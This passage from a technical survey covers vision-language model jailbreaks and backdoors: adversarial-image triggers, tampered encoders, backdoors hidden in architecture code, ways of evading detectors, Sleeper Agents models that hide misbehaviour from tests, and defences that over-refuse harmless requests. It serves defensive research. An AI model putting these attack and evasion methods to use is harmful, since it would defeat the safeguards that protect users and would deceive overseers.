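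Cropping and resizing barely changed the border attack's success rate, but random noise lowered it from 89.5% to 74.0% on the photos with short questions and from 95.5% to 45.5% on the generated pictures.

The attack succeeded less often when the target was a function call, a line of code that would make the assistant's software delete an account. The model wrote the call correctly in 46.5% of cases, compared with 89.5% for the violent sentence, which is still dangerous if the software carries out such calls unchecked. Across ten randomly chosen pairs of trigger and target, the average success rate was 65.1%.

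Even without the trigger, the altered pictures changed some of the wording of the model's answers, and on MiniGPT-4 they changed a great deal of it. The trigger word still worked 59.5% of the time when written in lower case. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the attack could make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

*Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) changes the image less noticeably, by at most 8/255 per pixel value, and uses a trigger that users might supply themselves. The model answers normally over several turns until the user asks for advice on a topic such as which shares or phone to buy, then recommends what the attacker chose. The attack still worked when the researchers reworded the questions. It suits a third party who posts a picture online, because the attacker doesn't need to be present when someone asks.

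### Is it a backdoor if the model hasn't changed?

Lu and colleagues call their attack a backdoor because the harm is prepared at one time and caused at another, whereas an ordinary adversarial image does both at once. They imagine someone sticking a printed pattern onto a robot's camera, after which the robot behaves normally until a person says the trigger word. To its owner, this robot would look just like one with a backdoored model. The demonstration was conceptual and used no real robot.

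But this attack leaves the model unchanged, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here. Wiping the lens would fix the robot, and other robots with the same model would be unaffected. Nothing has been planted in the weights for inspection or retraining to remove. "Adversarial image with a text trigger" is more accurate. The pictures in *Under the Skin* are also adversarial images, but they activate a real backdoor, and removing it from the weights should make them useless as triggers.

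### Tampered vision encoders

A VLM built on a public, frozen vision encoder inherits any fault in that encoder. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents BadVision, an attack that exploits this. The attacker fine-tunes a public encoder on 5,000 pictures and republishes it, without knowing which VLMs will use it. The fine-tuning uses pictures with a trigger, but the VLM developer's own training data stays clean.

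If *f* is the original encoder, *f*′ the tampered one and *I*\* a picture the attacker has chosen, the fine-tuning aims for

$$\cos\big(f'(I+\delta),\, f(I^{*})\big) \approx 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \cos\big(f'(I),\, f(I)\big) \approx 1$$

The method aims to make the encoder represent any picture containing the trigger δ as if it were *I*\*, while representing other pictures as before. It optimises δ first, within 8/255, so that the weights need to change less. A further loss term trains the encoder to ignore other noise patterns, which helped the encoder evade DECREE, a detector for encoders that are unusually easy to mislead.

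In tests on five sets of pictures, LLaVA-1.5 with the tampered encoder described the attacker's picture 100% of the time when the trigger was present. For MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder, the figure was 98% to 99%. With the original encoders, an optimised noise pattern of the same strength succeeded at most 53% of the time on LLaVA and 3% on MiniGPT-4. The backdoor also worked in the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B without extra training. When the trigger was absent, the tampered encoder lowered LLaVA's scores on eight benchmarks by only 1.4 points on average.

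BadVision gives the model a false picture, whereas some other VLM backdoors, such as the TrojVLM attack described by Lyu, insert fixed text into the answer. If the photo assistant sees an empty road instead of a parked car, it can answer follow-up questions about the road consistently, which makes the deception harder to spot.

Liu and Zhang tested for false descriptions, not for compliance with harmful requests. Neither their work nor *BackdoorVLM* shows whether an attacker could publish an encoder that removes refusal in a VLM the attacker has never seen. Guard models may be at more immediate risk, since one that used the same encoder would probably also process the image as the harmless picture.

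### A backdoor in the model's code

A downloaded model often comes with code that defines how its layers fit together. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) hide a backdoor in this code. The attacker is the publisher or someone who can alter the published files, and doesn't need to poison data or retrain the model. The trigger is a word in the text rather than an image, but it can change how the model judges images.

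The added code checks for the word and changes the activation *a* at one layer:

$$a' = a + T(x)\,s$$

*T*(*x*) is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, so the model works exactly as before when the trigger is absent. The vector *s* is a scaled difference between two average activations, like the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. The check for the word has no trainable weights, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change it.

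When the trigger was present, one version of *s* made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse 100% of harmless questions about pictures and LLaVA-1.5-7B refuse 98.7% to 99.8% of them. Another version made both models judge every harmful picture in two large collections to be harmless. If a company used such a model as an image filter, anyone who knew the trigger word and could get it into the filter's text input could get harmful pictures past the filter. Briglia and colleagues did not try to make the VLMs comply with harmful requests.

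The attack works best if the attacker includes images when calculating *s*. On LLaVA, a vector calculated from text alone caused refusals 64.8% of the time on one test set. Pairing each text with the same black image raised the figure to 98.7%. This is more evidence that adding an image changes the activations involved in refusal.

People may find such code hard to recognise. The researchers gave 14 machine-learning practitioners a clean and a backdoored version of the code for each of two models and asked which they preferred. Eight chose the backdoored version for Qwen3-VL, and ten did for the other model. Nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them that there might be a backdoor and gave them five more minutes, and one participant found it in one model. The group was small and the time short, but the participants had only four files to read, whereas a company would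 have to search a whole software package.

An automatic monitor that looks for unusual changes in activations from one layer to the next did better. It flagged all 500 triggered inputs to Qwen3-VL and wrongly flagged 2.6% of normal ones. Briglia and colleagues warn that an attacker could evade it by spreading the change over several layers.

### Gaps between separate checks

A developer could perfectly inspect the training images and filter what users type, yet still miss these attacks.

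| Attack | Inspecting the VLM developer's training pictures | Filtering the user's text |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Finds nothing, because the poisoned examples are text | Finds nothing, because the trigger is in the picture |
| Lu and colleagues | Finds nothing, because the attack involves no training | Works only if the filter knows the word |
| Liu and Zhang | Finds nothing, because the encoder was altered earlier | Finds nothing, because the trigger is in the picture |
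| Briglia and colleagues | Finds nothing, because the fault is in the code | Works only if the filter knows the word |

Inspecting the text training data might expose the first attack, but only if the developer realises that a text-only dataset can also affect how the model responds to pictures. The attack by Lu and colleagues needs both an altered picture and the right word, so tests that change only the picture or only the text would miss it.

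## Defences against jailbreaks that use images

Developers can place a defence at any stage between receiving an image and delivering an answer. Most defences suit particular attacks. Removing fine noise may disable an adversarial image, but it leaves a printed request readable. A filter that reads only text may stop a typed request but miss the same words in a picture. Many defences also block harmless requests. For example, the photo assistant might decline to give the colour of a car because something in the street scene resembled an attack.

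### Cleaning the image

An adversarial image works because many small pixel changes push the model in the same direction. Blurring, compressing or denoising the image before the model receives it can disrupt those changes. This filtering doesn't refuse any requests, so its main drawback is lost detail, such as the lettering on a distant shop sign. It does little against typographic images, which contain the harmful request as written text, because a filter that leaves ordinary signs readable also leaves that text readable.

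Some detectors compare the picture with an altered version of it. CIDER cleans the picture with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, and checks how much this changes the match between picture and question. MirrorCheck has the VLM caption the picture, has an image generator draw the caption, and compares the drawing with the original. JailGuard makes eight variants of the input and checks whether the model answers them differently.

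*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested CIDER, MirrorCheck and JailGuard on adversarial images made with Qi and colleagues' 2023 method. The target models were LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM, and each detector was set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. CIDER caught 4.3% of the adversarial images on Qwen2.5-VL and none on the other two models. MirrorCheck caught at most 8.3%. JailGuard caught 44.0% on CogVLM but only 2.2% on Qwen2.5-VL, and it took 15 to 21 seconds per input.

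Accepting more false alarms would help in some cases. MirrorCheck scored an adversarial image as more suspicious than a harmless one 93% of the time on LLaVA-1.6, but only 36% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL, which is worse than guessing. The test measured only detection. Cleaning an image might still restore the model's refusal even when the detector does not flag the image.

Other methods leave the image unchanged. *CLIPure*, covered in the overview *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), cleans the vectors that the encoder produces. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) rewords the question, splits it into smaller ones and combines the answers, on the theory that an altered image is unlikely to mislead the model in the same way every time. The paper reports consistent gains on captioning, classification and questions about images, but these tasks test perception rather than refusal of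 harmful requests.

### Adding a safety instruction

AdaShield is the best-known defence that works through the prompt. As *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) describes it, AdaShield adds an instruction before the user's question, telling the model to check both the image and the text for unsafe intent, refuse if it finds any, and otherwise answer normally. This suits attacks that use printed requests or staged scenes, which a model can often recognise as harmful once it checks.

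AdaShield's defensive instruction has a fixed version, written by a person, and an adaptive one. For the adaptive version, a language model repeatedly rewrites the instruction using a small set of malicious examples, producing a pool of instructions for different attacks. AdaShield then picks one by its similarity to the current input. If none is similar enough, it can omit the instruction to avoid making the model overcautious with harmless users. This could also leave the model without added protection against an unfamiliar attack.

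*MMJ-Bench* (2024) tested both versions on six open VLMs with the pictures from MM-SafetyBench. The average ASR fell from about 22% to 3.5% with the fixed instruction and 2.0% with the adaptive one. The fixed instruction reduced the rate from 34.5% to 0.5% on LLaVA-1.6, but only from 12.5% to 6.5% on the smaller MiniGPT-4. All the pictures existed before the test, so no attacker had a chance to respond to the defence.

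An attacker with white-box access can adapt to a safety instruction quite easily. The instruction is part of the text *x* in the attacker's loss, so the attacker can include it when optimising the pixels and search for an image that overcomes it.

### Describing the image in words

If a model refuses more reliably when a request arrives as text, a developer can convert the image to text. A defence called ECSO does this with up to four calls to the same model. The model answers the question as usual, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it is, the model writes a description of the image relevant to the question, then answers again using the description instead of the image. The method suits harmful content that a caption would mention. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) notes the overhead of the extra passes through the model.

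In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that ECSO's measured benefit can depend on an unrealistic test. They disguised harmful requests as typed code or formal logic and attached an unrelated picture. ECSO's later calls include the user's question. A real system would have only the disguised text to use there, but a researcher also has the original request and might insert that by mistake.

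Without a defence, the attack success rate across two open models and two disguises was 43% to 53%. ECSO reduced it to between 12% and 35% when given the original request. When ECSO was given the text the attacker actually sent, the rate stayed at 43% to 52%, and none of the four changes was statistically significant. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO reduced the rate by 63 percentage points with the original request, but by only 3 with the attacker's text.

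Almost all the benefit came from the last call, in which the model answers again, although the researchers had expected the plain request to help the model recognise harm. The test had replaced a disguised request with a plain one, which the model then refused. These experiments put the harmful content in the text, so they don't show how well ECSO handles the harmful pictures it was designed for.

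A defence can also react to something irrelevant. ECSO does nothing without an image to describe, but in the unrealistic version of the test, a blank white picture was enough to activate it. In the same set of experiments, the setup with the best safety score on Google's models refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests. A test that contains only attacks would not reveal this problem, because a system that refuses nearly every request would look safe.

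### Training on refusals with images

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduced VLGuard, the first public dataset of safety examples with images. It contains 2,000 training images, about half of them harmful. Each harmless image is paired with an acceptable question and a harmful one, so a model can't do well by reacting to the image alone. Harmful images each have a single instruction and a reply that explains the problem. GPT-4 with vision generated the questions and replies.

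Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on these examples and 5,000 ordinary ones, which took less than an hour on two data-centre processors. The ASR fell from 90.4% to 0.0% for FigStep and from 72.6% to 0.2% for harmful pictures in VLGuard's own test set. In a separate run without any privacy examples, the model still rejected harmful pictures that concerned privacy, so the training generalised beyond the topics it covered.

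Safety examples in text alone did not have this effect. They reduced compliance with plain typed requests from 6.5% to zero, but FigStep still succeeded 87.0% of the time. This is some of the clearest evidence for mismatched generalisation in VLMs, since the same model learned to refuse requests printed in images only when its safety data included images.

To measure how much the safety training made LLaVA refuse harmless questions, Zong and colleagues asked it ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. LLaVA answered 91.2% of them before the training and 80.8% after it. When the training left out the 5,000 ordinary examples, LLaVA answered only 41.6%. The language model inside LLaVA had answered 74.0% before it learned to use images, so the defended VLM was still less cautious than the language model it was built from.

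But these questions had no pictures, and other researchers found that VLGuard-trained models refuse more harmless instructions when a blank image is added. The tests also counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. FigStep is a fixed attack, but images optimised with white-box access made the trained models more harmful than they were without an attack, though still less harmful than the original models.

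### Training on adversarial images

Adversarial training prepares a model for optimised pixels by attacking it throughout training:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,I,y)} \; \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, I+\delta)$$

The inner search finds the pixel change δ that makes the right answer *y* least likely, and the outer step adjusts the weights θ so that the model still gives *y*. If the inner search takes ten gradient steps, each example needs about eleven passes through the model instead of one.

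Most of the methods in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* train only the vision encoder. One of them, FARE, trains the encoder to produce nearly the same vectors for an altered picture as for the original. A developer can then put the retrained encoder into an existing vision-language model. The main drawback is poorer performance on ordinary pictures, and several of these methods were designed to reduce that loss. According to Xu and colleagues, adversarial training also often fails against types of attack that the training didn't include.

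*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more recent test, with encouraging but narrow results. It attacked models with white-box adversarial images at bounds of 16/255, 64/255 and 128/255, the largest of which lets each pixel value change by up to half its full range. At every bound, the models with the paper's robust alignment produced less toxic text than the baseline models, with or without further adversarial training. The test used about 1,200 toxic instructions and scored the outputs for insults, threats and similar language, so a model could score well and still give dangerous advice in polite language.

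### Reading the model's activations

A jailbreak can suppress refusal while leaving signs of harm inside the model. Liang and colleagues built a detector that looks for these signs without training on any attacks. At each layer *l*, a simple classifier reads the activation $a_l$ and estimates the probability that the request is unsafe:

$$s_l = \sigma(w_l \cdot a_l + b_l)$$

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained these classifiers on 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful requests, each with a matching picture, and kept only the layers where accuracy was high. The result is a short list of probabilities *s*, one per layer.

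A second network learns what this list looks like for harmless requests. It compresses the list and then tries to rebuild it as $\hat{s}$. Because it has practised only on harmless requests, it should rebuild their lists well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the error is too large:

$$\lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert^2 > \text{threshold}$$

The table shows the share of attacks that each detector caught while flagging 1% of harmless inputs, averaged over five attack methods. Two used adversarial images, and the other three used disguised text or manipulated pictures.

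| Detector | What it examines | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | Picture redrawn from a caption | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| CIDER | Denoised picture | 2.4% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| JailGuard | Answers to altered inputs | 11.0% | 1.5% | 20.9% |
| HiddenDetect | Activations | 49.1% | 8.7% | 49.9% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 56.8% | 84.6% | 41.1% |
| Liang and colleagues | Activations | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

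The new detector took 0.25 to 0.62 seconds per input. It needs access to the model's internals, which a provider has and an outside customer doesn't.

The 1% false alarm rate understates the problem. The harmless inputs in this test came from SEED-Bench, a collection of questions about pictures. The detector separated attacks less cleanly from harmless questions in MM-Vet2, a different collection. The researchers had chosen an alarm threshold for practical use, based on a third collection. For LLaVA, the threshold was 0.075, but the average error on MM-Vet2 was 0.107. The average was also above the threshold for the other two models, so the detector would probably flag many ordinary MM-Vet2 questions. The detector may be reacting partly to how unusual a question is rather than how harmful it is.

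Developers can also use activations to change an answer. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* takes refusal directions from text requests and uses them to steer a VLM that receives images, so it needs no harmful images for training. Steering can also make the model refuse harmless requests, as Arditi and colleagues found in text models. The paper compares its method with one that trains a classifier on activations and replaces unsafe answers with a fixed refusal. It treats the classifier as an upper bound because the classifier's training data included jailbreaks.

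### Guard models

A guard model that reads only text cannot detect a harmful request that appears only in an image. Zhang and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests through three guards, first as typed text and then as plain printed text in an image. WildGuard and a version of Llama Guard 3, which both read only text, blocked 100 and 81 of the typed requests respectively, but none of the printed ones. GuardReasoner-VL, which also reads images, blocked 99 in each format.

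The text-only guards also let through all 200 harmless requests sent as images, because the software never passed the images to the guards.

How much this gap matters depends on the model behind the guard. Pixtral-12B complied with 60% of the printed requests when it had no guard, 59% and 61% with the text-only guards, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. InternVL3-8B refused most of them on its own. With one text-only guard, 91 of its 100 replies counted as refusals, although the guard had blocked nothing. With GuardReasoner-VL, all 100 counted as refusals, and 99 of those came from the guard. Judged by the totals alone, the two guards would seem almost equally good.

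Requests disguised as code or formal logic also often got past WildGuard, which blocked only 28 to 30 of 100. The models themselves refused another 34 to 44.

WildGuard caught more typed attacks than Llama Guard 3, but it also blocked more harmless requests. Going by the differences that Zhang and colleagues report, WildGuard blocked about 13% of ordinary harmless requests and 78% of harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous, while Llama Guard 3 blocked about 1% and 10%.

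Guards that read images can also react to wording. *Omni-UBench* (2026) gave guards harmless inputs phrased like known multimodal jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a guard, flagged 37% of them, and the newer MiMo-V2.5 flagged 15%. Another test replaced all the harmful content with meaningless filler. One small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, still flagged 87% of the inputs on average, so its high detection rate on real attacks is weak evidence that it can tell harmful inputs from harmless ones.

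### A low error rate among a million requests

Suppose the photo assistant receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A filter catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else. The number of false alarms is

$$0.005 \times 999{,}900 \approx 5{,}000$$

In that case, fewer than 2% of the alarms are real attacks. An assistant that refuses every flagged request turns away about 53 harmless users for each attack it stops. The 1% false-alarm rate used to compare the detectors above would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

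A developer can reduce the number of harmless requests blocked by sending flagged requests to a slower, more careful check. If that check clears 95% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the attacks, about 250 harmless requests and 86 attacks remain blocked. The calculation assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which may be optimistic if both are similar models.

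Companies that deploy models must balance blocking jailbreaks against limiting false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes classifiers that guard against misuse for hacking. Because of the model's abilities, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce the classifiers' false alarms. It had found no jailbreak of critical severity.

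### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Attackers can learn which defences a system uses. Many defences are public, and Zhang and colleagues cite work in which outsiders used response codes, timing and wording to tell almost perfectly whether a guard had blocked a request or the model itself had refused it. A defence that works only while attackers are unaware of it may therefore not work for long.

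The earlier toy model of an image score shows how knowing the weights helps an attacker. The model adds up 150,528 pixel values, each multiplied by a random weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and the photo assistant normally complies 5% of the time. An attacker who shifts every value by two brightness levels, in whichever direction raises the score, increases it by 11.8, and the assistant complies almost every time.

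The developer now adds a filter that replaces each two-by-two block of values with its average. Many of the attacker's changes cancel out, so the score rises by only about 3.0 and the assistant complies 50% of the time. But an attacker who knows about the filter can change all four values in a block in whichever direction helps more. The score then rises by 4.4 and compliance reaches 82%. The filter still provides some protection, but testing it only against an attacker who doesn't know about it would greatly overstate how much.

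Detectors have the same weakness. If *D* is the detector's alarm score, an attacker with white-box access to the model and the detector can look for an image that defeats both:

$$\min_{\delta} \; -\log p(y^{*} \mid x, I+\delta) \; + \; \lambda\, D(x, I+\delta)$$

The number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. Liang and colleagues' detector consists of simple networks with gradients, so an attacker could include it in such a search. They acknowledge that they didn't test attacks aimed at the model's internal activations. Their near-perfect results therefore apply to attacks that are new to the detector, but not to attackers who know about it.

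In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested four defences against a stronger attacker than most such tests use, an automated system that had improved through practice against an undefended GPT-4o. They ran it on 1,680 requests from MM-SafetyBench, with and without the defences. Two of the defences, AdaShield and VLMGuard-R1, work through the prompt. The other two are guard models, and an attack counted as successful only if the harmful reply also got past the guard.

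| Defence on GPT-4o | ASR, all requests | ASR, illegal activity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 87.6% |
| AdaShield | 52.7% | 55.7% |
| VLMGuard-R1 | 49.2% | 37.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.2% | 60.8% |
| LlavaGuard | 64.2% | 84.5% |

Every defence reduced the overall success rate, but at least about half of the attacks still succeeded. LlavaGuard made almost no difference to requests about illegal activity, perhaps because its developers designed it mainly to assess images. AdaShield stopped only about a third of the otherwise successful attacks here, compared with most of them in the 2024 benchmark. The two tests used different models, so the attacker may not explain the whole difference.

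Some of the requests are fairly mild, such as the MM-SafetyBench questions that ask for legal, financial or medical advice. The attacker also could not test attacks against any of the defences beforehand. An attacker who could might have higher success rates than those in the table.

Cui and colleagues tested the defences one at a time, so their results don't show whether combining them would work better. Some evidence supports putting a check outside the model. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which Deep and colleagues tried nine defence setups against prompt injection. An adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but did not get past output filtering with fixed rules. Fixed rules suit narrow targets, such as replies that contain a licence plate number, but rules that recognise all dangerous advice would be much harder to write.

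### Repeated attempts

Even a small success rate gives an attacker good odds if attempts are cheap. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Real attempts aren't fully independent, as the FigStep results showed, so the true figure may be lower. But attackers also learn from failures, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed.

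A provider can limit the number of attempts. If it suspends an account after ten failures, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 10% per account. The attacker would then need several accounts, which would give the provider more opportunities to notice a pattern. This doesn't protect open models, which an attacker can run privately as often as they like.

### How current frontier models fare

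The September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests. On single harmful requests, it gave harmless responses slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. Over longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. The card's summary of these tests gives no separate result for requests with images.

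The card also shows that the extra safeguards matter. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production protections, the model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic found that another recent model, Claude Mythos 5.1, accepted unverifiable claims of permission somewhat more readily than Opus 5. An attacker could make such a claim in an image as easily as in text, for example with a picture of a fake official permit.

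Independent tests of image jailbreaks mostly involve slightly older models. Cui and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 79.3% of requests to Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 83.0% of requests to ByteDance's Seed 2.0, though it had practised only on GPT-4o. The benchmark's own fixed pictures succeeded on 3.7% and 9.5%, respectively. Testing these models only with the fixed pictures would have made them seem quite safe.

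Filters around a model can considerably change an attack's success rate. When Zhang and colleagues sent disguised text requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's content filter kept the success rate close to zero before they added any defence. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so their success rates can't be applied to those models.

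## Finding and removing backdoors

A developer who tests a backdoored model in the usual way will probably conclude that it is safe. Suppose the photo assistant refuses to read out the plate in all 10,000 street scenes in a test. The developer can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.03% of similar scenes. But if none of the test scenes contained the trigger, the developer learns nothing about scenes that do. Scores on ordinary tasks don't help either, because a successful backdoor leaves performance almost unchanged on inputs without the trigger.

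The table lists the main alternatives roughly in the order a developer could use them. Much of the evidence for them comes from image classifiers or text-only models.

| Method | What the developer needs | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the training data | The full training set | The poison looks ordinary, or entered through another component |
| Reconstructing the trigger | Weights, gradients and a guess at the planted behaviour | A wrong guess, or a trigger that isn't a small pattern |
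| Inspecting activations or weights | The model's internals | The backdoor leaves no recognisable trace |
| Retraining on clean data | Weights, clean data and computing power | Clean examples don't change the response to the trigger |
| Removing suspicious parts of the weights | Weights, and usually a trusted earlier version | The earlier version already contains the backdoor |
| Watching inputs in use | Control of the running model | Inputs with the trigger look like ordinary ones |

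### Screening the training data

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, mention filters that flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. Such a filter might catch a trigger that is a meaningless string, but it would miss one that is a common word, and it doesn't examine images.

The answers in the training data may be easier to check than the triggers. To stop the photo assistant from refusing, an attacker has to supply examples in which it reads out a license plate, and a guard model could search for those examples without knowing the trigger. This wouldn't work on human-feedback data, which is supposed to contain harmful answers. It also wouldn't expose a backdoor whose answers look harmless, such as a false description of a street.

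Screening can help even if it misses some poisoned examples. If an attacker supplied 200 of 20,200 examples and the screen catches 90% of the poisoned ones, 20 remain. Most of the backdoors against refusal described earlier needed more than 20 poisoned examples, although a single poisoned caption gave an ASR of 60% in the ImgTrojan experiment. False alarms also do less harm here than in a filter that users face, because users don't notice when wrongly discarding 5% of the 20,000 clean examples removes 1,000 from the training data.

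A developer who can't find the poisoned training data can try to confine its effects to one part of the model. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from November 2026, describes this as one of three ways to disable backdoors before anyone triggers them. The developer adds several specialised blocks to the model and trains it so that the malicious behaviour collects in one of them. Setting a single control value to zero then switches that block off. In most tests, across four model families and three kinds of attack, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from almost 100% to between 0% and 10%. The method requires control of the training, so it can't clean a downloaded model that has already been trained.

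### Reconstructing the trigger

With white-box access, a developer can search for an input change that sets off the backdoor. For a visual trigger, the search looks for a small change δ that produces the suspected behaviour *y*\* on many pictures $I_k$ and questions $x_k$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_k -\log p(y^{*} \mid x_k, I_k+\delta) \; + \; \lambda \,\lVert \delta \rVert$$

The second term penalises large changes, and λ sets its weight. The method works best on image classifiers, which have a fixed list of possible answers. Neural Cleanse, for example, tries every class in turn. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the classifier may have a backdoor.

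A VLM can write any text, so the developer first has to guess what the attacker planted. Backdoors against refusal are also hard to confirm because researchers have found adversarial images that defeat refusal in nearly every open VLM they attacked, even without a backdoor. Finding a δ that makes the photo assistant comply therefore doesn't show that anyone tampered with it. The developer would have to show that this δ is unusually small or simple compared with those for clean models. The search would still miss triggers that no fixed pattern can reproduce, such as a mismatch between the question and the picture.

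In February 2026, Microsoft published research towards a practical backdoor scanner for text models with public weights. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the scanner relies on signals typical of poisoned models. A scanner that reconstructs phrases could be useful for VLMs with text triggers, but it would not reconstruct a pattern in an image.

### Looking for signs in the activations

Lyu found that a trigger word in a backdoored text classifier draws attention away from the words that should decide the answer. The detector AttenTD looks for this shift. Another detector, TABDet, feeds a model many candidate triggers and checks whether its confidence in the correct answer drops abnormally.

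Attackers can train backdoors to evade checks based on attention. Lyu also developed an attack that controls where attention goes during training, and the resulting backdoors resisted detection by several measures of attention. In VLMs, some triggers may produce only a weak attention signal even without such training. In *BackdoorVLM*'s heat maps, attention concentrated on a patch trigger but spread out when the trigger was a faintly blended picture.

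Anthropic has reported that simple probes (classifiers that read activations) can catch backdoored text models. But a direction in the activations that reveals a backdoor doesn't necessarily control it. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) built a direction from the same six questions Anthropic used, then steered 16 backdoored models by pushing their activations along it. This worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a developer normally doesn't know the trigger. The study also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

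### Retraining and the sleeper agents experiment

The best-known evidence on retraining comes from text models. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors and then tried to remove them with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, all standard safety methods. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoors persisted, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which the model was trained on prompts that had drawn out bad behaviour, sometimes taught it to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it behaved better in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

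The toy model of poisoned training helps explain this, because clean examples changed only the assistant's general tendency to comply, not the weight on the trigger. Retraining can therefore make the photo assistant refuse more reliably on ordinary pictures without weakening the trigger.

In a real network, the same weights serve many purposes, so retraining on clean data can also disrupt the response to the trigger. How often this happens seems to depend on the training method. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) found that clean fine-tuning with LoRA is notably ineffective at removing backdoors from text models. Luong and Chen attribute this mainly to how weakly LoRA changes the weights, rather than to how few directions it can change them in. Li and Kim warn that some successful removals in earlier papers depended on unrealistically large training steps.

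Later training can make a backdoor harder to notice. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), planting a backdoor in a small coding agent lowered its score on one set of programming tasks from 31.0% to 24.1%. Reinforcement learning afterwards restored its performance but barely changed the attack success rate. A developer who compared only the final scores would have missed the earlier drop, which was the only visible sign of tampering.

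The results for VLMs are more mixed than those in *Sleeper Agents*. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted six backdoors with visual triggers in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared several defences, including retraining on clean data, Fine-Pruning (which removes rarely active neurons and then retrains) and their own method, OrthoPurify. The table shows the range of attack success rates across the six backdoors.

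| Model and task | No defence | Clean retraining | Fine-Pruning | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 82–100% | 28–98% | 1–87% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 92–100% | 88–99% | 0–98% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 96–100% | 5–96% | 1–97% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 97–100% | 0–94% | 0–100% | 0% |

Clean retraining almost always failed on LLaVA. On Qwen3-VL, it reduced the ASR of five of the six question-answering backdoors to 7% or less, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell from about 84 to between 9 and 65. It worked well in one case, where the trigger was a slight warping of the picture and the ASR for captions fell from 99.8% to 4.9% with no loss of quality. A developer couldn't rely on this, because checking whether the retraining worked requires having the trigger.

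### Removing directions from the weights

OrthoPurify uses the difference between the suspect model and its public starting point. If $W_0$ is a layer's original weights and *W* its weights after fine-tuning, the update is

$$\Delta W = W - W_0$$

A standard decomposition splits this update into directions, ranked by size. The developer then fine-tunes the original weights for a few steps on 64 clean examples and decomposes that update too. Most of the main directions in the two updates should be similar, because both models were learning the same task. In LLaVA, most were within 30 degrees of each other. One differed by more than 70 degrees in each of the six attacks. OrthoPurify treats any direction that differs by more than 50 degrees as suspicious and removes it:

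$$W' = W - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

The columns of *D* are the suspicious directions. The calculation happens once, before anyone uses the model, and doesn't require the trigger.

OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 24 main tests. Most scores on ordinary tasks stayed about the same or improved, but in the worst question-answering case, the score fell from 70.2 to 61.4. The method also worked on LLaVA when the attacker had trained all 7 billion parameters. Against BadVision, which tampers with the vision encoder, it reduced the attack success rate from 96.9% to 6.8%, compared with 2.7% when the trigger was absent.

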